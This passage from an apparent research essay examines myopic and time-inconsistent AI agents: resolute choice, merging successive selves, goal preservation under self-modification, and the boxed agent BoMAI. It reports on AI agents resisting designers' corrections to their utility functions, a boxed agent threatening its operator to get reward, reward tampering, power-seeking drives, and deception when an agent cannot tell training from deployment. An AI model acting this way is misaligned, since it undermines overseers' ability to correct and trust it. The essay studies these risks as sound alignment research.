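One could always imitate McClennen's agent by giving self 2 an enormous aversion to breaking plans that benefit everyone. Rabinowicz makes a similar point about wise choice. He thinks one can reduce it to sophisticated choice by redescribing the problem, though this has drawbacks and only works up to a point. So behaviour alone may not show whether an agent is resolute or has acquired a new preference. The distinction matters more for how an AI system would become resolute. If resoluteness is a preference, an earlier self could give it to a later one, which is a form of self-binding. If it is a way of choosing, every self must already use it, and it would have to come from the system's design or training.

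### Choosing a whole policy in advance

Updateless decision theory, which AI alignment researchers developed, also has an agent choose a whole policy instead of one act at a time. The agent follows the policy it would have picked before learning what situation it is in. *Partial Agency*, an online essay that describes its contents as very rough intuitions, links this idea to myopia. In a game, a player's strategy affects the result through what the player does and through how other players respond to knowing the strategy. The standard account of equilibrium has each player optimise the direct effect and ignore the effect of others knowing the strategy. The essay calls an agent "partial" if it leaves some means of influence unused in this way. It counts myopic agents as partial, along with agents that treat whatever they already know as fixed, and associates foresight and updatelessness with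 "full" agency.

Self 2 can likewise affect its result in two ways, through its act and through self 1's prediction of its policy. Once self 1 has continued, the early reward is worth 9 to self 2 and the late one 6. But if self 2 were choosing a policy that self 1 would predict, a policy of taking the early reward would lead self 1 to stop and leave self 2 with 0, while a policy of taking the late one would bring 6. An agent that chose policies this way would take the late reward without having to respect an earlier self's plan.

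The agent would still need a set of preferences for comparing policies. Which set it uses hardly matters in the two-self example, because both selves rank the late reward above stopping. When selves disagree, as they do about waiting until Wednesday for the 30, the result depends on whose preferences the agent uses. Choosing by the Monday self's preferences would have the same effect as freezing that self's weights.

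The essay also gives a reason not to assume that training will produce such agents. A system generally learns by doing similar things many times and getting feedback, so its learning is roughly episodic. The essay tentatively suggests that selection processes reward partial agency by default, and leaves open whether other kinds of training could get closer to full agency.

### Moving horizons and separate episodes

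A moving-horizon agent can have plans worth keeping by McClennen's standard. Suppose its window is three steps long and it gives full weight to every reward inside it. Self 1 can take a reward of 2 immediately, which ends the task, or continue. If it continues, self 2 chooses between a reward of 3 at step 3 and a reward of 4 at step 4. The reward of 4 is beyond self 1's window, so self 1 values it at zero.

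A naive agent continues and then takes the 4, leaving self 1 with nothing. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the 2, which leaves self 2 with nothing. A resolute agent takes the 3, which is worth 3 to both selves. Compared with sophisticated choice, resoluteness would benefit every self that has a choice here, without needing a lock, a fine or an edit to the agent's weights.

Resolute choice could also settle which equilibrium an agent follows in an open-ended task. In the postponement environment with a two-step window, self 1 does better with a plan to stop at step 2 for 2/3 than by stopping immediately for 1/2. The plan is also better for self 2, which would get nothing if the agent had already stopped. Self 2 will want to carry out the plan if it expects self 3 to wait. It needs resolve only if it expects self 3 to stop, because waiting would then bring 3/4.

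If a moving-horizon agent carried out every plan to the end of its window before making another, it would behave like a fixed-episode agent, just as it would if it repeatedly froze its weights temporarily. But the pragmatic argument doesn't justify keeping every plan. If self 2 must choose between a reward of 1 at step 3 and a reward of 2 at step 4, and self 1 can't prevent the choice, self 2 loses by deferring to self 1.

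Bratman's test does not help this agent either. The saver's later selves regret spending the money, but no later self of the moving-horizon agent regrets having taken the 4. Self 3 prefers the 4 to the 3, and self 4 receives it. The shift in preferences is permanent, so no later self returns to the preferences behind the original plan.

There is also a practical obstacle, because a receding-horizon planner discards its plan at every step and so has no plan to be resolute about. To be resolute, it would have to store the plan, check whether anything unexpected had happened, and give the plan some weight in its next choice. A developer could write this in as a fixed rule, but a later self that cannot replan is bound by its designer, whereas McClennen's claim is about agents that could replan and see a reason not to.

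A fixed-episode agent doesn't need resoluteness within an episode, because its selves carry out the plan anyway. Its first self would gain nothing by adopting a plan for the next episode, and McClennen's argument assumes that there is something to gain. There is no such gain in the button test, because a plan to leave the button alone would help self 4 at self 1's expense.

Something outside the agent's weights would have to supply the benefit. For example, an evaluator might give the system extra reward in this episode if it detected an intention to act against its interests in the next. Self 1 would then be in much the same position as the person whom the billionaire approaches. But Kavka's drinker still has the million dollars while he is ill, whereas self 4 would suffer the loss after the reward had gone to an episode that it doesn't care about. Self 4 would be better off if self 1 had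 never made the plan. The arrangement would therefore fail McClennen's test unless the evaluator also gave self 4 a benefit that outweighed the loss.

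## Merging the selves into one long-horizon agent

A merger replaces the separate selves with one agent that maximises a single weighted sum of their preferences. The merged agent gives some weight to what each self wants, unlike a self that imposes its own weights on its successors. It uses the same sum at every step, so it is time-consistent. If the sum includes selves far in the future, the merged agent also has a long horizon, even though none of the selves has one. Some alignment researchers expect capable AI systems to develop towards this kind of agent. If they are right, developers cannot count on a myopic system to stay myopic.

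### Gains that separate selves miss

The case for merging starts from the fact that selves who choose separately can miss Pareto improvements, which are changes that make at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In the two-self example, a sophisticated self 1 stops, although both selves prefer the late reward. Stopping is worth 8 to self 1 and 0 to self 2, while the late reward is worth 9 and 6. The late reward is the only outcome that both prefer to stopping, because the early reward is worth only 5 to self 1.

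Abram Demski, who wrote *Partial Agency*, has proposed thinking of myopia in general as refusing certain Pareto improvements. An agent that took all of them would behave as if it used the same weights on rewards in every decision, so it would not be myopic.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves the mathematical result behind this merging for two parties who build or buy one machine to act for both, such as two countries or a couple who want a household robot. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for both parties. Critch shows that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, for some choice of weights.

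The proof assumes that the machine can choose between whole policies at random before it starts. Suppose three policies are worth 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 to the two parties. The third never has the highest weighted average, because it always scores 4 and one of the others always scores at least 5. But if the machine can toss a coin between the first two, each party gets 5 on average, so the third is no longer Pareto optimal.

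The merged agent maximizes self 1's value plus w times self 2's value. Stopping scores 8, taking the early reward scores 5 + 9w, and taking the late reward scores 9 + 6w. The late reward always beats stopping, and it beats the early reward as long as w is less than 4/3. With equal weights, the scores are 8, 14 and 15. If w is greater than 4/3, the merged agent takes the early reward, and self 1 gets 5 when it could have had 8 by refusing to merge.

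A Pareto optimal outcome can therefore be worse for one self than what it would get alone. The early reward is Pareto optimal because any change would make self 2 worse off. A naive agent ends up with this reward, so in this example only the sophisticated agent misses a Pareto improvement.

The figure of 4/3 also depends on the scale of self 2's preferences. Doubling self 2's discount weights from 3 and 1 to 6 and 2 would double its values without changing any of its choices. Equal weights would then favour the early reward by 23 to 21. Treating both selves equally therefore has no definite meaning until somebody decides how to compare their values.

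### Pressure from self-improvement

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) made the related argument that self-improving AI systems of almost any design will try to represent their goals as utility functions, protect those functions from change and behave like the rational agents of economic theory. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

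Omohundro explained the reasoning in a talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could use up its resources driving in circles. Markets and natural selection create pressure to fix only the weaknesses that competitors have already found, but an AI that examines its own design can look for every possible weakness. It has a reason to remove them if this doesn't take too many resources. He added that irrationality in a system often comes from a conflict between parts that are each locally rational, which is a fair description of an agent whose selves disagree.

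The hyperbolic agent that prefers 30 on Wednesday to 16 on Tuesday, but only until Tuesday, has a weakness of this kind. Suppose it starts with a claim to the 16. On Monday it would pay 1 to exchange this for a claim to the 30, because it values the 30 at 10 and the 16 at 8. On Tuesday it would pay 0.5 to change back, because it now values the 30 at only 15. It ends up with the 16 it started with, minus the 1.5 it paid.

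A sophisticated agent avoids this trap without merging. On Monday it foresees that it would reverse the exchange, so it won't pay for the first half. The threat of exploitation is therefore a reason to become sophisticated, but a sophisticated agent may still end up with 8 and 0 instead of 9 and 6.

Impatience alone does not make an agent exploitable in Omohundro's sense, which requires that the agent lose resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. *Partial Agency* suggests that a patient agent could pump money out of one that discounts steeply. But a steep exponential discounter that sells a large future reward for a small present one gets something it values more.

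His argument is also a better argument for consistency than for merger. A self that protected its utility function, as he expects AI systems to do, would pass on its own weights and make no concessions to its successors.

*AI prediction case study 5* separates two versions of Omohundro's thesis. The weaker version is that a generic AI design could end up with these drives, and the study finds strong evidence for it in his paper. The stronger version, that such a design very likely would, needs more assumptions.

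One such assumption is that an agent can improve its way to full rationality from wherever it starts. The online essay *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* questions this, suggesting that imperfect agents will sometimes try to become more rational but that there may be limits self-improvement can't get past, just as nobody reaches infinity by repeatedly adding 1. Random changes and evolutionary pressures might still get a system past them. The essay also treats rationality as partly a design choice, since developers can make agents myopic or give them a flawed model of the world.

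A commenter on the essay defended convergence with the example of an agent hard-coded to believe that 51 is prime. If it built a successor, it would see no need to write this belief in, because it would expect any competent system to discover such facts, so the error would disappear in one generation. This may well happen with false beliefs, but a short horizon is a preference. A moving-horizon self has a reason to want its successor to care about rewards inside the self's own window, but not about later ones. Another commenter saw no systematic force on an AI's basic goals, only chance and the developers' edits.

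### Pressure from training

Demski had long assumed that there was "immense pressure toward full agency", and that attempts to build AI systems without full agency would probably fail. *Partial Agency* gives his reasons for doubting this. One is that partial agency seems to be everywhere in nature, and another concerns how learning assigns credit.

Suppose a system learns to predict a series of items, and a slightly worse prediction of the first would make the second much easier to predict. Training on the first item weakens the parts of the network that produced the worse prediction. Training on the second strengthens whichever parts predicted it well, and these need not be the parts that made it easier. Parts that predict the second item well without worsening the first prediction can gradually displace the parts that make the second item easier. The network then misses an overall gain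 because the learning rule scores each prediction separately. Reinforcement learning does better at this because it accounts for how an action affects later rewards, but usually only within an episode or under a discount factor.

Demski conjectured that no learning system can eventually learn to take all the Pareto improvements. He compared the problem to mechanism design, the economics of setting up incentives, which is known for proofs that one can't have everything one wants. But he also gave a reason to think the conjecture is false: self-modifying systems often have grounds to become more consistent, and if that tendency is strong, it should not be hard to push a system toward consistency. The conjecture is vague because he did not define what it would mean to learn to take every improvement.

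Several people disputed his doubts. One argued that evolutionary algorithms, which keep the best-scoring candidates from a large population, would favour candidates whose behaviour made later rounds easier. This commenter withdrew the argument after discussing it with Demski, because every other candidate also benefits from the easier round.

A second commenter thought that full agents might be simpler than partial ones, and that many learning processes would therefore favour them. Such an agent could also look myopic during training, either because it discounts the future or because it is deceptive. Demski accepted the point about simplicity but replied that manipulative strategies should still lose in the long run if training penalises them.

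A third commenter argued that a system able to reason could follow the same arguments as the researchers, and so should move towards full agency if it were trying to maximise some simple function of the whole history of the universe. This is plausible, but a system with that aim already has a long horizon. The argument explains how it might overcome obstacles to pursuing that aim, but not how a system that cares about three steps would come to care about a thousand.

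### Adding up the windows

Suppose a moving-horizon agent has a window of H steps and each self gives full weight to every reward inside it. Give self k a bargaining weight of γᵏ in the merger, where γ is a number between zero and one. From step H onwards, exactly H selves count a reward at time t: self t and the H−1 selves before it. The total weight on that reward is

γᵗ + γᵗ⁻¹ + … + γᵗ⁻ᴴ⁺¹ = γᵗ · (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γᴴ⁻¹)

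The expression in brackets is the same for every t, so the total is proportional to γᵗ. This is ordinary exponential discounting with no cut-off. The table shows the totals for a two-step window and γ = 0.9.

| Step | Selves that count the reward | Total weight | Ratio to previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | – |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | 0.81 + 0.73 = 1.54 | 0.9 |
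| 4 | 3 and 4 | 0.73 + 0.66 = 1.39 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 4 and 5 | 0.66 + 0.59 = 1.25 | 0.9 |

Step 1 has a low weight because there is no earlier self to count it. From step 2 on, the merged agent is indistinguishable from an exponential discounter with a δ of 0.9, although none of its selves looks further than one step ahead. If the task never ends, the weights on all steps add up to 18, and only 2.61 of this falls on steps 1 and 2. More than 85% of the total weight is therefore on rewards that are worth nothing to self 1.

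The exponential form depends on choosing γᵏ as the bargaining weights. If every self had the same weight, every step from H onwards would count equally. In an endless task the total could then be infinite, and the agent might have no best plan. *Partial Agency* mentions this difficulty when it says the limit of no discounting is not always well defined. If self 1 had all the weight, the merged agent would have only self 1's window. The calculation proves that one can build a long-horizon agent out of short-horizon selves, but it doesn't determine which bargaining weights the selves would choose.

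### Tying the terms to dates

A merged agent stays consistent only if it adds up the parties' preferences once and attaches the resulting weights to calendar dates. Suppose two parties discount by factors of 0.5 and 0.9 per day, and the agent averages their weights. The averages for delays of zero to three days are 1, 0.70, 0.53 and 0.427. The ratios between successive averages are 0.70, 0.76 and 0.81, so the agent discounts less steeply the further ahead it looks.

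If the agent averages the two parties' valuations anew each day, its preferences reverse. Suppose it can have 73 on Tuesday or 100 on Wednesday. On Monday these are worth 51.1 and 53, so it plans to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 73 and 70, so it takes the 73. Each party discounts exponentially and is consistent on its own, so the inconsistency comes entirely from redoing the average each day.

Jackson and Yariv show in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011) that this holds generally. If people differ in their discount factors but otherwise get the same satisfaction from each reward, any weighted sum of their preferences is present-biased, as long as at least two people with different discount factors have some weight. They also show that any time-consistent way of combining such preferences that respects unanimous agreement must be dictatorial, meaning that it follows one member's preferences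 and ignores everyone else's. The journal version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), has the same result. In an earlier abstract, *Collective Time Preferences*, they concluded that a decision-maker made up of several "personalities" must be time-inconsistent.

In one of their examples, discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a large population, and the sum of everyone's weights on a reward t days away is proportional to 1/(1+t). The agent that took the 16 on Tuesday uses this same hyperbolic weighting, so it behaves exactly like a crowd of consistent people who recalculate their joint preferences every morning.

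*Collective Intertemporal Choice* (Millner and Heal, 2016) points out that Jackson and Yariv's result requires the group to weigh delays in the same way on every date, so it does not rule out every merger. Without this requirement, the group can be consistent if each member's share of influence at date τ is proportional to its initial share multiplied by its discount factor to the power τ. In the example with 0.5 and 0.9, the patient party's share rises from 50% on Monday to 64% on Tuesday and 99.7% after ten days. With these shares, the 100 is worth 75.7 on Tuesday, so the agent waits as it planned. The same shares result from taking the average once and never revising it.

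Millner and Heal make the same point about Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiment, in which people chose reward streams on behalf of others with different discount factors. Three-quarters of the choosers were present-biased and fewer than 2% counted as time-consistent. But no one chose again after time had passed, so the experiment could not show whether they would have kept their plans.

Moving windows lead to a similar problem if the agent repeats the merger at each step and counts only the present self and later ones. With a two-step window and a γ of 0.9, today's reward has a weight of 1, because only today's self counts it. Tomorrow's reward has a weight of 1.9, with 0.9 from today's self and 1 from tomorrow's. This agent would put off collecting a reward forever, even if the reward shrank by 40% every day, because 0.6 × 1.9 is more than 1. To avoid this, the agent must keep counting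 the interests of past selves, such as self 1's interest in step 2, even though those selves have already made their choices and can no longer enforce their interests.

### Selves with different beliefs

Critch shows that if the parties disagree about facts, a Pareto optimal machine must judge each party's utility by that party's own beliefs. It must also shift the parties' weights over time, rather than keep them fixed, to favour the party whose beliefs better predicted what the machine observed. Suppose two parties start with equal weights, and the first thought the probability of rain was 0.8 while the second thought it was 0.4. If it rains, the first party's weight becomes twice the second's. Both can agree to this in advance, as people do when they bet, because each expects to be proved right. If the parties have the same beliefs, the weights never shift.

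Selves that start with the same beliefs and only update them on shared evidence could use fixed weights. But if a developer retrains the system between steps, the later self may hold beliefs that the earlier one would never have reached from the same evidence, and a merger would then need terms for settling the disagreement. Critch also assumes that the parties know the machine's policy and each other's beliefs, and have finished adjusting to what they learned in the negotiation. Two governments could perhaps come close to meeting these conditions, but self 1 and self 50 cannot negotiate at all.

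### Who sets the terms

Each of Critch's parties has some leverage because it can leave and build its own machine. But a later self can't threaten anything before it exists, and by the time it exists, self 1 has already acted.

Millner and Heal describe two situations that differ in this way. In the first, the twins Ada and Bertha inherit equal shares of a fortune on their 60th birthday. Ten years later Ada has spent most of hers, and a planner who divides what is left equally would have to take from Bertha's savings. Most people would find this unfair and so want the original terms to stand. In the second, a country discovers oil, and each generation decides how much to extract. Earlier and later generations have "no voice in current decision processes", so each generation will probably apply its own priorities afresh. Successive selves are more like the generations than the twins, because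 only one of them can choose at a time.

If self 1 can rewrite its successors, it has no need to compromise. In the two-self example, any value of w below 4/3 leads to the late reward. Setting w to zero also does this, and amounts to freezing self 1's own weights. If self 1 can't rewrite its successors, self 2 can drop the agreed terms and take the early reward once self 1 has continued. A real compromise requires either that each self can block an arrangement but not dictate one, or that someone else imposes it. A developer who trains a system on its total reward over a whole run is in effect choosing the bargaining weights on behalf of every self.

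Self 1's interests also limit how far-sighted the merged agent can be. In the postponement environment, where stopping at step n gives a reward of n/(n+1), the merged agent with a two-step window and a γ of 0.9 stops at step 3 and collects 3/4. Under naive choice the agent never stops, so merging helps selves 2 and 3 and leaves self 1 no worse off. But self 1 could get 1/2 by stopping immediately, and it places no value on a reward at step 3. It would gain from the merger only if the merged agent stopped at step 2, which happens when γ is below 8/9.

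The limit is stricter in the example with a three-step window, where self 1 can take 2 immediately or let self 2 choose between 3 at step 3 and 4 at step 4. If γ is above 3/4, the merged agent takes the 4, which leaves self 1 with nothing. Self 1 would therefore accept only a γ below 3/4, and the resulting agent gives a reward less than 6% of the weight it would give the same reward ten steps sooner. In both examples, any merger that self 1 would accept produces an agent that discounts noticeably. Self 1 would refuse the terms needed to produce the patient agent that worries alignment researchers.

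Later selves would see the bargain differently. Self 20 benefits if earlier selves gave up rewards for its sake, so it would be glad they had merged. But those sacrifices are in the past, and from step 20 onwards it is in the same position self 1 was in at the start. It would do best if the earlier selves had honoured the merger and it could leave.

For a fixed-episode agent, a merger gives each episode one bargaining weight. In the button test, pressing brings 1 in this episode and −10 in the next. If the next episode has a weight of 0.9, the merged agent doesn't press the button, because it would lose 9 to gain 1. The next episode's self avoids a loss of 10, but the present self gives up 1 and gets nothing in return. Moving-horizon selves can sometimes compensate each other because their windows overlap, so a reward at step 2 counts for both self 1 and self 2. Selves in different episodes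 share no rewards, so the later self cannot compensate the earlier one unless their choices are linked by something other than cause and effect.

The only improvements left are those that don't reduce the present self's reward. For example, two actions might earn the same reward in this episode, but one of them also tidies up files that the next task will use. A merged agent would always choose that action. A fixed-episode self is indifferent between the two, so it would not give up any reward to become an agent that cares about the difference.

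## The case that an episodic agent stays as it is

A fixed-episode self does not care about later episodes, and it already agrees with the other selves in its own episode. It therefore has no reason to bind its successors, bargain with them or give itself a longer horizon. Greater intelligence would not give it one, because better reasoning only helps an agent get what it already wants.

### Proofs that an agent keeps its objective

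Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, studied an agent that chooses two things at every step: an action, and the program that will make its next choice. It can keep its present program or install a different one. It values a program by adding up the utility it expects, with each further step multiplied by a constant discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

value of a program = utility now + γ × (value, one step later, of the program it installs)

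Hibbard proves in Proposition 4 that this agent never changes its program, and so never changes its objective or its discounting. The proof assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can neither read nor alter the program, and that the agent switches only if the new program is strictly better. For the agent to gain by switching, the new program would have to make a better choice than the old one at some later step, judged by the agent's present standards. But the old program always makes the best choice by those standards, so the agent cannot gain by switching.

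Miller and Yampolskiy's hyperbolic agent, by contrast, rewrites its discount function on Monday, because its discounting makes its present and later selves disagree. Hibbard's proof requires the old program to apply the same standards at the later step as the agent applies now, which a constant γ guarantees. Earlier in the same paper, he allows any weights that depend on the delay from the present. One of his examples is a moving-horizon agent, which gives full weight to every reward up to a fixed number of steps ahead and none to later ones. He replaces these weights with a constant γ before proving the proposition, to keep the formulas simple, but this also removes the disagreement that would give an agent a reason to rewrite itself.

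The table applies this to choices from earlier examples. It compares what the first self gets by leaving its successor alone with the most it could get by rewriting the successor.

| Agent and choice | Successor left alone | Best rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.6: 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Hyperbolic: the same choice | 8 | 10 |
| Moving horizon of three steps: 1 at step 3 or 2 at step 4 | 0 | 1 |
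| Fixed episodes of three steps: the same choice | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed episodes: any choice in the next episode | 0 | 0 |

Only the hyperbolic and moving-horizon agents gain from rewriting their programs. Proposition 4 assumes weights that shrink by a constant factor, so it does not strictly cover the fixed-episode agent, whose weights drop to zero at the end of the episode. But the same reasoning works within the episode, because the old program will keep applying the present self's standards. After the episode, nothing a program does matters to the present self. No switch is therefore a strict improvement, and under Hibbard's third assumption the agent keeps its old program.

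### Judging a changed self

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows what an agent must understand for this result to hold. It compares three agents that differ in whose utility function they use to judge the future and in whether they foresee that modifying themselves will change their later choices.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects later choices to come from | Preserves its goals? |
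|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present or its changed policy | No, it wants to replace them |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Only by chance |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its changed policy | Yes |

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug. It can type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. The hedonistic agent types the command because it will judge all later games by the new function. The ignorant agent cares about winning but expects to keep playing as it does now even if it modifies itself, so it is indifferent to the command and might type it. The realistic agent foresees that a successor with the new function would have no reason to win, so it leaves its utility function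 alone.

The ignorant agent makes much the same mistake as a naive chooser, who also expects later selves to follow the present plan. The realistic agent predicts its later choices correctly, as a sophisticated chooser does. But Everitt and colleagues give all their agents a constant discount factor, so the realistic agent foresees no disagreement with its later selves that it would want to prevent.

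Everitt and colleagues also improve on Hibbard's treatment of ties, in which the agent keeps its program when another is equally good. They let the agent choose arbitrarily between equally good programs and prove that a realistic agent will still make only harmless changes. This holds because a discount factor above zero gives every future step some weight, so two programs can tie only if they serve the agent's present objective equally well.

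That stronger result does not carry over to a fixed-episode agent. Such an agent places equal value on two programs that would run only after its episode ends, even if one would do well in the next episode and the other would ruin it. It is realistic about its own episode but as indifferent to later ones as the ignorant agent is. It would accept 0.01 of reward in this episode to install a long-horizon objective that took effect in the next.

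The same indifference is useful to developers. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function. It may also modify itself to stop learning or exploring if either would lower its expected utility. A fixed-episode agent has no such reason to resist corrections that take effect after its episode.

### An episodic agent in a sealed room

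*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes in mathematical detail a fixed-episode agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door opens, and the agent receives zero reward for any remaining steps.

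An ordinary reinforcement learning agent might try to gain power over people so that it could control its own reward. BoMAI has no use for power over the outside world, because it can affect that world only through what the operator does after leaving the room. By then it has received all the reward for the current episode, which is all it tries to maximise. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) presents this as an exception to Omohundro's argument that an agent with almost any goal is likely to seek power.

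The agent must also believe this, which is harder to arrange. Its reward is a number in a computer's memory. It might suspect that the stored number is what counts, and that it could trick the operator into starting a process outside that would later change that number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits everything the agent has seen as well as the truth does, so more experience of the same kind would not rule it out.

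Cohen and colleagues address the problem through the agent's initial beliefs. The agent considers many possible models of the world and multiplies each model's initial weight by a number β, between 0 and 1, for every unit of memory the model needs to work out what happens during an episode. A model in which the outside world is frozen until the door opens has to track only the room. A model in which the agent's actions affect its reward through the outside world should need more memory. If β is 1/2, ten extra units of memory reduce a model's initial weight to about a thousandth.

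They prove that with a small enough β, the agent will almost certainly eventually plan only with models in which it can't influence its reward through the outside world. The proof assumes that nobody tampers with the computer and that the true model is among those the agent considers. The second assumption makes the agent impossible to build, because it would have to simulate the whole world and a great many alternatives. The proof also assumes that every sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true one. The evidence for this is slight. Among the better programs on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning, those that dealt with larger environments used more memory.

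The theorem describes only what happens eventually. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that, before then, the agent will soon learn that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This is plausible because a human mentor controls some episodes and could demonstrate the effect of opening the door many times. The mentor takes over less and less often, and in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

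BoMAI's indifference to the outside world also creates a risk within the episode. It could threaten the operator with harm outside the room unless it receives a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. Cohen and colleagues reply that the operator could defeat any such threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. A more ordinary problem is that the agent gains by convincing the operator, whether or not its answers are correct.

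### Objectives about outputs alone

BoMAI's objective depends on an event in the world, the arrival of reward, so its designers have to block every improper way it might bring that event about. Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed building agents whose objectives don't depend on consequences at all. He distinguishes objectives about the state of the world, the agent's own experience and its output. An agent with an objective about its experience might gather resources to run simulations of itself having good experiences. An agent with an objective only about its output would ignore everything the output causes.

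A system that predicts the next word in a text has a reason to influence what people write if its goal is for its predictions to come true. If its goal is only to output the word that best fits the evidence it already has, influencing people does not help. That goal does not depend on what happens at the system's next step, let alone in the next episode.

Demski pointed out that one can turn any goal about the world into a goal about outputs by scoring each output by its expected effects. An agent that maximised this score would behave just like one with the original goal. Hubinger accepted this, so his proposal requires a score that can be calculated without predicting the output's effects. Another researcher added that "output" must mean the mathematical result of running the program rather than the physical state of a memory chip. The chip is part of the world, and an agent that cared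 about its state might try to protect it.

The proposal still allows self-fulfilling predictions, though Hubinger was not very worried about them as long as no hidden aim determined which one the system made. The restriction also makes some work harder to specify. A developer who wants a program repaired cares whether the repair works, but the system could aim only to produce the edit a skilled programmer would make.

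### Rationality without a duty to other selves

A critic might grant that a fixed-episode agent has no motive to change and still call it irrational for not caring about its own future. This criticism is wrong according to the present-aim theory, which Parfit described in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On that theory, people have most reason to do whatever would best achieve the aims they have now. According to the rival self-interest theory, they should make their whole lives go as well as possible, with equal concern for every part.

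Parfit argued that the self-interest theory is hard to defend because it lets people favor their own interests over other people's, but not their present aims over their future ones. If it is reasonable to ask why one should make sacrifices for other people's aims, it seems equally reasonable to ask why one should make them for aims one doesn't have yet. On the simplest version of the present-aim theory, an agent that gains 1 in this episode and makes its successor lose 10 acts rationally. Parfit also described a version in which rationality requires certain aims, and the agent would be irrational if concern for one's own future were one of them.

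The philosopher Brian Hedden defends a more general view in *Time-slice rationality*. He argues that when we judge whether someone is rational, we should treat the relation between two time-slices of that person much like the relation between two people. A time-slice is a person at a particular time, so it corresponds closely to a self. Lenman's *Reasons without Humans* identifies two central claims in Hedden's book *Reasons without Persons* (2015). The first is that every requirement of rationality concerns how a person is at a single time. The second is that people's beliefs about their own attitudes at other times should play the same role as their beliefs about other people's attitudes.

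Hedden is motivated partly by puzzle cases in which it is unclear whether an earlier and a later person are the same person. He thinks that what it is rational to do now should not depend on whether they are. Such cases are easy to produce with software, because a developer can copy a program, restart it from an old version or retrain it between episodes.

His view conflicts with the widely accepted rule that people should update their old beliefs on new evidence. It also leaves little room for resolute choice, because an earlier self's plan has no more authority than a friend's. By the same reasoning, the hyperbolic agent that lost 1.5 by exchanging its claim and then changing it back need not have been irrational on either day. A dealer could make the same profit by trading with two people with different tastes.

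The main objection is that some requirements of rationality seem to apply over time. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that at least one does, the requirement to fill in the details of one's partial plans. For example, someone who plans to visit a friend in the spring must choose a date and buy a ticket. If they never do, they seem to have gone wrong, even if they made no obvious mistake on any particular day. Podgorski (2016) goes further and endorses a purely diachronic approach, in which all norms of rationality concern what happens over time.

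Hedden answers that norms that apply to an agent at a single time can explain everything about rationality that needs explaining. If the traveller still wants to go and believes that today is the last day to buy a ticket, not buying one is a mistake today. If they no longer want to go, they have made no mistake. Hedden's answer is less convincing when there is no last day and each further delay does almost no harm.

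A fixed-episode agent can largely avoid this dispute. Its selves will fill in any plan for the current episode because they all want it to succeed, and it has no plans for later episodes. But Hedden's view permits the agent to ignore its successors without requiring it to. A self may also care about them, as people may care about strangers, and the theory does not predict whether an AI system will.

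### Objectives that outlast the episode

An agent trained in separate episodes can still care about what happens after an episode ends. Suppose a system wants the program it is writing to work, rather than wanting a high score for it. The program will still exist next week, and the system's later selves may repair or break it, so the system has a stake in their choices.

This agent cares about something after the episode, so it is not a fixed-episode agent. To get one, the developer has to make sure the objective includes a time limit. BoMAI's objective has a limit because it counts only the current episode's rewards, and an objective about outputs alone doesn't need one. For an agent that writes programs, an objective with a limit would be "the program passes its tests at step 10" rather than "the program works". But if programs that pass at step 10 usually keep working, agents with either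 of these two objectives will earn almost the same reward in training, so training gives little reason to expect one objective rather than the other.

### Uncertainty about the end of the episode

An agent that cares only about its own episode may not know how long the episode will last. Suppose that after each step there is a 99% chance that the episode continues. The agent then weights a reward t steps away by 0.99ᵗ, which is about 37% at 100 steps. It acts like an exponential discounter and has a stake in choices hundreds of steps away. Its present and later selves still agree, so it has no reason to bind the later ones, but its horizon may be much longer than its developer intended.

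An agent may also be unsure where it is in a sequence. *Open Problems with Myopia* changes the button test so that pressing gives the agent 1 now but costs every agent after step 1,000 a reward of 10. A self that knows it is at step 5 presses the button, but one that thinks there is more than a 10% chance it is past step 1,000 does not, because its expected loss is greater than the 1 it would gain. Similarly, a system that cannot tell whether it is in training or deployed might behave deceptively because of what it would gain if it were in training.

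The essay suggests that planning with only the most probable model of the world, as BoMAI does, might help. An agent that thought there was a 20% chance of being past step 1,000 would ignore that possibility and press the button. But as a commenter pointed out, this does not help when that possibility is the most probable one. An agent that put the chance at 60% would treat it as certain and not press the button.

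A better solution is to make the end of the episode unmistakable. BoMAI can learn from experience that it receives no reward after the door opens. A system working in a chat session has no equivalent of the door if the user might resume the session later.

### Weak long-term aims

Another commenter on the essay expected current training methods to encourage several kinds of short-sighted behaviour, but doubted that these methods could stop a system from rewriting itself to be more far-sighted, because long-term values seem likely to prevail when a system reasons at length.

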